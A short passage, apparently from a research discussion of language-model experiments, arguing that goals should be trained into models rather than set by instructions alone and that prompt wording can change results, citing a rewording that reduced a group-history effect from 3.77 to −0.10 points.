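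Instructions alone would be a weak way to create such goals. Training the goals into the models and using real money or computing time would be better. Experimenters should also try several wordings, because wording can change the results. When Chen rewrote the instructions as plain prose, the effect of group history on one smaller model fell from 3.77 points to −0.10.
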